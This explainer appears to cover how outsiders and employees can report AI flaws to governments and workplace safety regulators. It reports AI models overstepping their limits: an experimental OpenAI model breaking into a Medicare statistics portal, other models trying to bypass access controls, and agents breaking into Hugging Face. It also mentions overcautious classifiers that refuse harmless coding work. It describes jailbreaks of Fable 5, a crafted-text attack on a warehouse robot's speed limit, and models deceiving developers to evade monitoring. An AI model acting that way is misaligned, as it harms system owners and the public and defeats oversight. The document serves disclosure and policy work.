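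Outsiders who report problems get more support under cybersecurity law. Under Article 12 of NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, each member state must choose a national computer security incident response team to coordinate vulnerability disclosure. Anyone can report a vulnerability to the team and ask to remain anonymous. The team must follow up diligently and protect that anonymity. It can contact the companies affected, help the finder, and negotiate a publication date, much as CERT/CC does in the United States.

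These teams are less certain to accept a report of a jailbreak. NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include events that harm people other than a system's users, so a finder could argue that a jailbreak giving help with weapons qualifies. A response team used to handling database leaks may disagree. It is much easier to argue that a flaw qualifies if it lets a hidden instruction make an AI agent send out its owner's files, and for that kind of flaw NIS2 is probably the best route an outsider has in Europe. However, the response team's role is to coordinate, and Article 12 gives it no power to order a developer to fix anything.

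### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is unusual in giving the public a place in its incident-reporting system. The law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with earthquakes and wildfires, to set up a mechanism that both developers and members of the public can use. But they can use it only to report a "critical safety incident", which the law limits to four situations:

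1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

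A frontier model, for this purpose, is one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found the same threshold in the enacted laws of New York, Illinois and Connecticut. Bills in other states use different thresholds, such as 25 deaths in New Jersey and more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in Michigan.

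A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

A report from the public has to include the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. An outsider will often struggle with the last two, because most of the evidence is inside the company. The Office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, and the law doesn't require it to reply to the sender. Someone with evidence of a qualifying incident should therefore ask the Office how it currently accepts public reports,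 keep proof of the submission, and not treat silence as a judgement on the evidence.

California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but it need not have caused any deaths. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel.

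New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The faster deadline is an improvement, but the final law defines an incident more narrowly than the version the legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have covered a critical failure of a model's controls that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of severe harm, a test that a serious universal jailbreak could have met. Later amendments brought the definition closer to California's, which generally requires that harm has already occurred.

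The federal government may also challenge these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. The order doesn't repeal any state law by itself, and Disclose.io still listed the California and New York measures as law in August 2026. But a successful challenge could quickly suspend the duties, so a finder planning to use either law should check for a court order.

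### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Australia has no equivalent of SB 53 yet. A 2026 case shows what can happen when a developer decides for itself when and how to notify a government.

In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model a research question about government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had difficulty finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI hadn't authorised. It found a way into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, then ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files.

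OpenAI models also accessed three other Australian government services, with less serious results. At one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the models tried to bypass access controls and failed. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone's medical records had been accessed, and the government has described the data taken from the Medicare portal as aggregated.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

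| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaches the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Agency staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff start to check whether the vulnerability is real |
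| 15 September | They confirm it |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told |

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, learned of the breach 83 days after it happened and 29 days after OpenAI recorded it. OpenAI discovered the breach only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. That review covered billions of runs, which helps explain why OpenAI didn't find the breach until August, but does much less to explain the four weeks that passed before Services Australia learned of it.

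The email also understated the incident. It described a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one, with a routine check of the inbox and then of the bug. That response would have been reasonable for a faulty server, but it was much too slow for a break-in to a government system by an AI company's model. The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but OpenAI's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Waiting four weeks for a full picture hadn't prevented this mistake. An early notice will often contain mistakes too, so the sender should give a named contact and promise corrections.

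OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the government's own inquiry, the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, though it considered the company's cooperation since then constructive. OpenAI had waited a month and then emailed a general inbox, which gave the government neither prompt nor detailed information. According to the review, a government depends on developers for such information because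 they can see more of their models' behaviour and emerging risks than anyone else.

PM&C also criticised the government. Australian agencies had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber activity, but these weren't designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the problem was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early enough. This criticism deserves as much attention as that of OpenAI, because a deadline for developers would have brought the email forward without making anyone in Canberra read it sooner or pass it on.

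### The rules Australia is planning

The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November 2026. The third is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour (an AI acting against its developer's intentions) and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, among other things. Accepting this recommendation doesn't create a duty to report, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review sets no reporting rule or start date.

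According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the fourth recommendation is that the government explore ways to support prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as protections for disclosures by AI developers "and others". These would be modelled on Australia's existing Limited Use rules, which restrict what the government can do with information that organisations volunteer about a cyber incident. If "others" came to include independent researchers, Australia could offer them protections that neither the AI Act nor SB 53 does. The recommendation leaves open whether researchers are included, and the Limited Use rules don't stop a developer from suing the person who made a report.

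Separately from the review, the government announced six duties for developers of the most advanced models. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists them as security controls, management of serious risks, independent evaluation, fast incident reports, published safety frameworks, and compliance with updated standards. A new regulator would enforce them with significant penalties and work with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

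That regulator doesn't exist yet. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, but hasn't given a specific date or the size of the penalties. It has promised further consultation, so the duties may change. A parliamentary committee added more than 40 recommendations in its final report in late November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

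The definition of an incident will matter more than the penalties. The Medicare breach would probably not have been reportable under California's law, since it caused no injury and came nowhere near a catastrophe. If Australia copied California's wording, a similar breach might also go unreported. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory would have had five days to report the breach if it fell within the AI Office's remit and the Office considered it serious. When reporters asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether the incident would have broken Australia's proposed laws, he didn't answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny.

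British MPs want similar powers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a power to stop dangerous activity among ten gaps in the UK's approach.

### A dangerous jailbreak that has harmed nobody

Suppose an outsider finds a universal jailbreak that gets a leading model to give real help with a biological weapon. The outsider can reproduce it, but nobody appears to have used it for harm.

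| Place | Must the developer report it to an authority? | Where could the outsider take it? | Would an employee who reported it have protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Not as a serious incident | A market surveillance authority, if it suggests a breach of the AI Act; a national response team, if the team accepts it as a vulnerability | Yes, with reasonable grounds to believe it reveals a breach |
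| California | No | The attorney general, if it suggests that the developer broke its safety commitments | Yes, for staff who handle critical safety risks, if the danger is specific and substantial |
| New York | Probably not, even after the RAISE Act applies | The attorney general, on similar grounds, from January 2027 | Possibly, under general employment law |
| Australia | No AI-specific duty | The national cyber agency, if it accepts the jailbreak as a vulnerability | Possibly, under company law |

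None of these places has a legal reporting channel that clearly fits the finding. It doesn't qualify for California's public mechanism, which seems the obvious choice, because a report must explain why the event is a critical safety incident, and this one isn't. No catastrophic risk has materialised, and the fourth category doesn't apply because it requires the model to have deceived its developer, whereas here the user deceived the model.

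Europe comes closest. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk even if no incident has occurred. Signatories to the Code must also re-examine their safety frameworks when there is good evidence that these no longer work well enough, which can include evidence that safeguards have become less effective. They must give the AI Office any resulting update, unredacted, within five business days of its final approval. A jailbreak report sent only to the developer could therefore reach the regulator as a revised framework. But the developer decides whether the report is serious enough to prompt a revision, and the finder may never learn the decision.

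In both Europe and California, an outsider's best approach is to report a suspected breach of the law, using the jailbreak as evidence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer promises in its framework to test its safeguards against biological misuse before release, and a simple technique defeats those safeguards on the first day, the attorney general has something to investigate. The report should quote the promise and describe the result, but leave out the prompts.

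No law requires a model's safeguards to be perfect, and a developer can follow its framework carefully and still miss a jailbreak. A jailbreak that took an expert months to find is very weak evidence of noncompliance. The complaint is much stronger if the developer knew of the weakness and ignored it, so a record of earlier unanswered reports may be more useful to a regulator than another screenshot of the jailbreak.

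In Australia, an outsider has to report through the ordinary cybersecurity channel. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre accepts reports of vulnerabilities as well as incidents. It has issued an alert on the *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, which suggests its staff would understand the subject. But the centre advises and assists, and it has no AI law to enforce against a foreign developer.

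There are reasonable arguments for limiting reporting duties to actual harm. A single model can have dozens of universal jailbreaks, and a regulator that received a notice about each would soon stop reading them. A government collection of working jailbreaks would also be a valuable target for spies and criminals. Harm is also easier to define than the severity of a jailbreak, which developers and finders already disagree about.

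These are good reasons to keep the duty narrow, but weak reasons to have none. If a regulator learns of a biological-weapons jailbreak only after an attack, it is too late to prevent that attack. The law could require developers to report a jailbreak once they confirm that it reliably unlocks serious help with mass-casualty weapons. They could be allowed to describe its effect and the planned fix without handing over the prompts. Legislators can write a test based on evidence of increased risk, as they did in New York's original wording. Outsiders would still need a right to submit such findings themselves, since a developer can't confirm a jailbreak from a report it hasn't read.

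## When an AI flaw is a matter for workplace safety regulators

Most laws on AI incidents apply only after someone has been harmed, but workplace safety law requires employers to deal with dangers before they hurt anyone. An inspector can act on a report that someone might get hurt. Reporting a flaw that endangers workers to a workplace safety regulator may therefore achieve more than reporting it to an AI regulator, though workplace regulators can do nothing about most other flaws.

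The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in the United States, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in Britain and the Australian state regulators deal with risks to people at work. They usually act against the employer that uses an AI system. The company that built the system may be in another country and outside their jurisdiction, but the employer still has to keep its staff safe.

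### The test for a workplace flaw

An AI flaw is a matter for these regulators if the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Could the flaw injure someone, or make them ill, because of work?
2. Does a particular employer use the system at a workplace that an inspector could visit?
3. Could that employer reduce the danger, for example by switching the system off or keeping people away from it?

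An AI flaw is a matter for workplace safety regulators if it leads a maintenance assistant to tell technicians that a live machine has no power, or a scheduling program to give drivers routes they can finish only by skipping their rest breaks. Such systems are already in use. HSE studied about 250 cases of AI that companies were developing or using, and identified the control of equipment, including robots and autonomous vehicles, as one of four main areas, according to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*.

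A universal jailbreak that helps with biological weapons isn't a matter for workplace safety regulators, because the danger comes from whoever misuses the model and no employer can remove it by changing a workplace. Neither is a consumer chatbot that flatters people into stopping their medicine, because its users aren't at work. A customer service bot that leaks home addresses is a matter for a privacy regulator.

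Whether a workplace safety regulator covers an AI flaw can also depend on the country. If a hospital's dosage assistant confuses milligrams with micrograms, OSHA in the United States is responsible for the nurse's safety, not the patient's. British and Australian employers must also protect others affected by their work, though a health regulator will often be the better place to report a danger to patients. Safe Work Australia, which writes the country's model safety laws, expects businesses to control both physical and psychosocial risks from AI.

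Some flaws are dangerous only if an attacker exploits them. In Britain these can still be a matter for workplace safety regulators, because HSE expects employers' risk assessments for AI to address cybersecurity threats. The position is less clear in the United States. OSHA has penalised employers for failing to protect staff from violent patients and clients, so a danger isn't automatically outside OSHA's authority because an outsider causes it deliberately. But a finder will have a stronger case if the flaw could also cause harm by accident.

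### The United States

OSHA's detailed standards cover familiar dangers such as unguarded machines. For dangers without a standard, OSHA relies on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The clause, listed in OSHA's *Workers’ Rights* (2024), requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

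A newly discovered AI flaw may not count as a recognised hazard, because nobody in the industry has heard of it. The finder can change that by sending the employer a clear written warning, which makes it hard for the employer to claim later that it didn't know.

Anyone who knows of a workplace hazard may report it, according to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but workers and their representatives have additional rights. Only they can file a "formal complaint" under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the agency's instructions to its staff. The complaint must be in writing and signed by a current employee or a representative. If OSHA decides not to inspect, it must explain why in writing, and the complainant can ask for a review. A representative can be a union, a lawyer, or a non-profit acting on a specific employee's complaint, normally with that employee's approval.

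An outside researcher's report is a non-formal complaint. It can still lead to an inspection if it alleges an imminent danger, or a violation that could cause serious physical harm, and OSHA finds reasonable grounds to believe it. Otherwise OSHA usually opens an inquiry, in which it describes the alleged hazard to the employer and asks for an answer within five working days. It then tells the complainant what the employer said. If the answer is inadequate, or none arrives, OSHA schedules an inspection.

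An inquiry can undermine an embargo because OSHA encourages the employer to post its inquiry letter where all employees can read it, and the letter may include anything the finder wrote in the complaint. The complaint should therefore describe the danger but leave out the technique. OSHA will withhold the complainant's name from the employer on request, for both formal and non-formal complaints, and OSHA's *File a Complaint* also allows anonymous reports. A researcher who has already written to the employer about the same flaw shouldn't expect to stay anonymous.

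A long embargo can also prevent OSHA from acting, because OSHA can't issue citations for incidents more than six months old. If a flaw has already caused an accident, a finder who waits 90 days for the developer uses up about half of that time.

### Britain

British safety law mostly sets goals and leaves employers to choose how to meet them. HSE considers that this law covers AI like any other technology. Employers must assess the risks of AI that affects health and safety at work, and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also supervises the design, manufacture and supply of machinery for workplaces, so it can act against the company that built a dangerous machine as well as the one that uses it.

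HSE shares enforcement with more than 380 local authorities. HSE covers factories, farms, building sites and hospitals, while local authorities generally cover offices, shops and warehouses, as HSE's *Local authority enforcement allocation* explains. There are exceptions, such as some container depots near docks. A robot in a typical warehouse can therefore involve two authorities, with the local council responsible for how the employer uses it and HSE for how the manufacturer designed it.

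HSE's *Tell us about a health and safety issue* is an online form for problems in workplaces and public spaces. People reporting an issue state their connection to it and don't have to be employees. HSE may ask for more information within three working days and aims to report the outcome within 15.

HSE doesn't give the reporter's name to the business, but it does pass on the details of the issue and warns that the business may guess who reported it. HSE will normally keep photographs and other documents confidential if it has a good reason to, but in very exceptional cases an inspector may release them to prevent serious harm. A finder should therefore not upload a working attack with the first report.

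HSE is still developing its approach to AI and plans new guidance in 2026/27. It has also studied AI in the control of hazardous industrial processes, with support from AISI. HSE's connection to AISI is useful when a finder's report needs both a safety inspector and someone who understands AI models.

### Australia

In Australia, reports go to state and territory authorities because Safe Work Australia isn't a regulator. Most of these authorities enforce model laws that place duties on designers of AI and other digital technologies, as well as on employers. Designers must make their products safe as far as is reasonably practicable and tell the businesses that use them about known hazards. A developer that learns of a dangerous flaw and doesn't warn its business customers may therefore have broken safety law, even if no AI law requires it to report anything.

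The employer also has to respond to a new hazard. Safe Work Australia expects businesses to review their safety measures when someone identifies a new hazard and before changes that may bring new risks, such as a software update. A finder can cite this expectation if an employer proposes to do nothing until the developer supplies a patch.

New South Wales has passed a law specifically on "digital work systems", which it defines as algorithms, artificial intelligence, automation and online platforms, but most of it isn't yet in force. According to state regulator SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, the law received assent on 18 February 2026, but only the provisions for preparing guidelines took effect. The rest will start on a date the state government chooses, at least one month after SafeWork NSW publishes the guidelines. In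 June 2026, SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* still described three stages of consultation and gave no start date. A finder who wants to rely on the law should check whether the main provisions have begun.

Once they do, the law will make three changes:

- It states expressly that an employer's general duty of care covers risks from digital work systems.
- It adds a duty to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that workers aren't put at risk by the way such a system allocates work.
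- It lets union officials with an entry permit require an employer's help to access and inspect a system that may be connected with a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice.

The duty on allocating work is mainly about management by software. The version of NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) that the lower house passed required employers to consider whether the system led to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance or unlawful discrimination. The duty would suit a finding about the drivers who have to skip their breaks. It adds little for a robot that might run someone over, because the existing duty of care already covers that risk.

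The union power could be more useful to researchers. Union officials can already inspect systems connected with a suspected breach, but this right is of limited use if nobody will show them how the software works. An outside researcher could tell a union what to look for, and the union could obtain workplace evidence that the researcher could not.

Other states may follow. A national review of the model laws, published in October 2026, calls for an AI strategy covering surveillance, work allocation and work intensity, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* by the ACTU, Australia's national union body. The ACTU welcomed the review.

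The states already accept reports from the public. WorkSafe WA's *Report unsafe work* says anyone can report, though the regulator gives priority to first-hand accounts. SafeWork NSW's *Safety complaints* asks people to try to resolve the issue at the workplace first if they can. A complaint must include the address, the exact problem and the name of whoever controls the site.

| Place | Who handles a typical warehouse | Can an outsider report? | Is the reporter's identity protected? | Published timing |
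|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OSHA, or a state agency in some states | Yes, but only workers and their representatives can make a formal complaint | Yes, on request | Inspections normally start within 5 working days of a formal complaint about a serious hazard |
| Britain | The local council, with HSE covering the machine's design and supply | Yes, HSE's form isn't limited to employees | HSE withholds the name, but the business may guess | HSE aims to give an outcome within 15 working days |
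| New South Wales | SafeWork NSW | Its procedure states no restriction | Inspectors need consent to reveal the source | Generally a visit within 1 business day for high-risk work, or 3 to 5 for moderate risk |
| Western Australia | WorkSafe WA | Yes | Contact details stay inside WorkSafe without consent | None stated |

The New South Wales times come from SafeWork NSW's 2017 *Customer Service Standard*, so they may have changed. Even so, several of these regulators promise outsiders more than AISI or CAISI does.

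### Retaliation complaints from AI company staff

OSHA also investigates employers that punish workers for speaking up. Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees who raise concerns about health and safety at work, and OSHA enforces similar provisions in 21 other federal laws, covering areas such as consumer products, nuclear power and securities. Someone dismissed for raising a workplace safety concern has only 30 days to file a complaint under section 11(c). According to OSHA, filing deadlines across the different laws range from 30 to 180 days.

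For staff at AI companies, the difficulty is that a complaint about a dangerous AI system may not count as a complaint about workplace safety. An engineer who warns that the company's test robots could crush a technician is raising a workplace safety concern, but one who warns that its chatbot will help to make a biological weapon probably isn't, even if the second danger is much worse. It is also unclear whether section 11(c) would cover an employee who loses their job for discussing an AI agent's escape with an outside evaluator.

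The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was written to close this gap. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report certain security failures, breaches of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. They would complain to the Department of Labor, OSHA's parent department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Employment contracts couldn't waive these rights. The bill gives no protection unless it becomes law, so an employee should check its status with Congress or a lawyer before relying on it.

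California's SB 53 already protects some of these employees through the state's Labor Code, and they can enforce those protections by suing the developer. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway for another reason.

SB 53 and section 11(c) hardly overlap. SB 53 generally requires the reported danger to come from a catastrophic risk. A faulty warehouse robot falls far short of that. A jailbreak for biological weapons could qualify, but it has little to do with workplace safety. An employee who isn't sure which law applies should get advice within days of any punishment, because of the 30-day limit.

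### A warehouse robot that ignores its speed limit

Suppose a researcher tests a warehouse robot in a laboratory and finds that crafted text can make its AI controller ignore the speed limit. The robot's manufacturer developed the controller. Several retailers use the same robot in warehouses where people also work.

The most important fact is whether anything besides the AI controller limits the robot's speed, and the researcher may not know this. If a separate device caps the motors or stops the robot when someone comes near, the flaw needs fixing but probably won't injure anyone soon. If only the AI controller enforces the limit, the robot could hit someone at full speed. The researcher should state in every report whether the tests included such a device.

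The developer, the employer and the regulator need different information:

| Recipient | What to send | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The exact text, the robot's model and software version, the test conditions, how often the attack worked, and the planned publication date | Nothing needed to reproduce the flaw |
| Employer | The robot's model, what it might do, and how to protect staff now | The crafted text |
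| Regulator | The employer's name and site address, who works near the robots, what could happen to them, and what the researcher has told the other parties and when | The crafted text, unless an inspector asks for it and can receive it securely |

If no accident seems imminent, the researcher should report the flaw to the developer first. The developer can confirm the flaw, say whether a separate device limits the robot's speed, and identify the warehouses that use the robot. The researcher should ask the developer to warn those customers within a few days. An embargo on the crafted text is reasonable while the developer prepares a fix, but employers should still know that the robot may speed up. They can keep people out of its path without knowing what the text says.

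If the developer won't promise to warn its customers, the researcher should next write directly to any employer they can identify. Five working days is a sensible time to allow for a reply, since OSHA normally gives employers that long to answer an inquiry. If the employer doesn't answer, or keeps running the robots among its staff without precautions, the researcher should go to the regulator.

Telling the employer before the regulator gives a careless company time to hide the problem. That is a good reason for an employee who fears retaliation to go straight to the regulator. It is a weaker reason for an outside researcher, because the employer can act sooner than any inspector and a written warning makes it harder for the company to claim it didn't know.

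The order changes when there is an imminent danger, which American law defines as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before normal enforcement could remove it. The robot would probably pose such a danger if it had no separate speed limiter, people walked among the machines, and a supplier's labels already carried text that triggered the flaw.

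In that case the researcher should telephone the warehouse first, because the people there can stop the robots within minutes. The researcher should then call the regulator the same day, even if the employer promises to act. The developer should also get the full technical report that day, but nobody should wait for the developer to reproduce the flaw before moving people away from the robots. The crafted text can stay under embargo throughout.

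If an American employer refuses to remove an imminent danger, federal OSHA has to ask a court for an order. British and Australian inspectors can issue a prohibition notice, which stops the dangerous activity without a court hearing. In Britain the researcher should call the local council about the warehouse and send HSE a separate report about the robot's design.

A researcher who calls any of these authorities should be ready to explain what an embargo is. The authorities' reporting procedures cover the workplace's address, the hazard and the people exposed to it, but not plans to publish a technical finding on a set date. The researcher should give that date at the start of the report and ask the regulator not to circulate technical details before then.

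The researcher will also struggle to answer some questions that OSHA staff may ask, such as how many people work near the hazard, on which shifts, and whether there have been near misses. Someone who works in the warehouse can answer these, and in the United States that person's signature also makes the report a formal complaint. A researcher who can reach a worker or a union at the site should offer to supply the technical explanation and let the worker decide whether to sign.

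## Whether to tell a government before publishing

Someone who finds a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks or weapons has to decide whether to tell a national government, and whether to do so before the public knows. With a faulty warehouse robot, it is usually easy to work out which authority to tell, because it is the one that inspects the warehouse. The choice is less clear for a jailbreak that could hurt people anywhere.

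The argument for telling a government early is that it can act when a developer can't or won't fix a flaw, and can use the time before publication to protect the people most at risk. But the finder must also trust officials to handle the information well. If they leak it, attackers may learn of the flaw before it is fixed. If they overreact, people lose a useful product and the next finder may decide to say nothing. If they keep the flaw secret to use it for spying, everyone else stays exposed.

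### How a jailbreak report took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive work, because the model is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that were supposed to stop the model from helping users find or exploit vulnerabilities.

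Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

It isn't clear exactly how the government heard about the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relays a Semafor report, in which a source close to the White House said that Amazon had flagged the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with the administration. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on X, saying only that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had come forward.

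An Amazon spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions" (Ma, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, 2026). The policy is reasonable, since officials would stop confiding in a company that publicised their conversations. But it means outsiders don't know whether Amazon told Anthropic before, after or at the same time as the government, which is what anyone else who finds a vulnerability would most like to know.

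According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

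Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and gave weaker models the tasks from the report. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

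On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a letter to the company that exporting the models no longer required a licence (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

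### What remains in dispute

Sacks's best argument is that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it was hard to deny that any technique giving the public that weapon was serious. There is also a case for acting before the evidence is complete, because waiting two weeks for tests would have given attackers those two weeks if the worst reading had proved correct. Sacks said the administration had issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

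Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts. It objected to recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak, arguing that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models.

Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who criticised strict NDAs, read the Amazon paper because Anthropic privately showed it to her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers worked with code containing known or deliberately planted bugs. They made requests that software defenders make every day, then needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing patches. She argues that this was not a jailbreak and that removing the ability would make the model worse at defence.

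Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic chose her, which is a reason for some caution, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has little obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. CyberScoop reported that dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They were supporting a principle more than assessing the evidence, because by Moussouris's account her colleagues hadn't read the paper.

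Moussouris was partly wrong about the fix. Anthropic did block the technique, but only by refusing legitimate work more often, as she had predicted. After Fable 5 returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders while their adversaries carry on.

| Question | Anthropic and its supporters | The administration and its sources |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It was narrow and exposed nothing that weaker models couldn't do | It opened up the restricted cyber abilities of Mythos |
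| Did Anthropic refuse to fix it? | Anthropic said the finding didn't justify a recall, and later blocked the technique | Amodei declined either to fix it or to withdraw the model |
| Did suspected Chinese access to Mythos play a part? | Anthropic says the White House didn't raise it when they discussed the jailbreak | A source told Semafor that it was part of the reason |
| Did earlier quarrels with Anthropic play a part? | Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the motive was really national security | Sacks said they did not |

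Anthropic has published its test results, but the government has not published the evidence for its more alarming view. Based on the public evidence, cutting off every user for more than two weeks looks disproportionate.

An earlier finding by AISI makes the order look even stranger. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that Anthropic had disclosed a jailbreak of Fable 5 in the model's documentation. AISI had built the jailbreak within hours for single exchanges and extended it within days to longer tasks by AI agents, yet the finding led to no export controls. The comparison has limits, because the two jailbreaks may have unlocked quite different things. But AISI had given its result to a developer that expected it, while the Amazon finding reached officials who had the power to restrict the model.

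Going to CAISI may not keep a finder clear of those officials, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. But a finder can give the developer and the government the same written report at the same time, so that a developer with only days to decide whether to withdraw a product is at least arguing about the same document as the government. CNAS notes that Anthropic described the government's case as resting only on "verbal evidence". Anthropic had the Amazon paper by 13 June, when Moussouris said publicly that she had read it, but it is unclear when Anthropic first received it.

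The episode may also discourage others from coming forward. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that AI companies might become less willing to discuss possible vulnerabilities with the government because Anthropic's openness seemed to have backfired. People outside the companies who find vulnerabilities may also hold back if they like a model and don't want it to disappear.

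### The severity framework

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic argued that developers had no agreed way to tell which jailbreaks were urgent, and governments had no agreed way to tell when to act. It was already drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and it published a version for cyber jailbreaks in early July. Anthropic intends each level, from 0 to 4, to be several times more serious than the one below. The four criteria work as follows:

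- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it, scores 4. A zero ends the scoring, and the jailbreak counts as merely informational.
- **Breadth** counts the targets or kinds of attack that the technique helps with, and is zero if it works on only one vulnerability.
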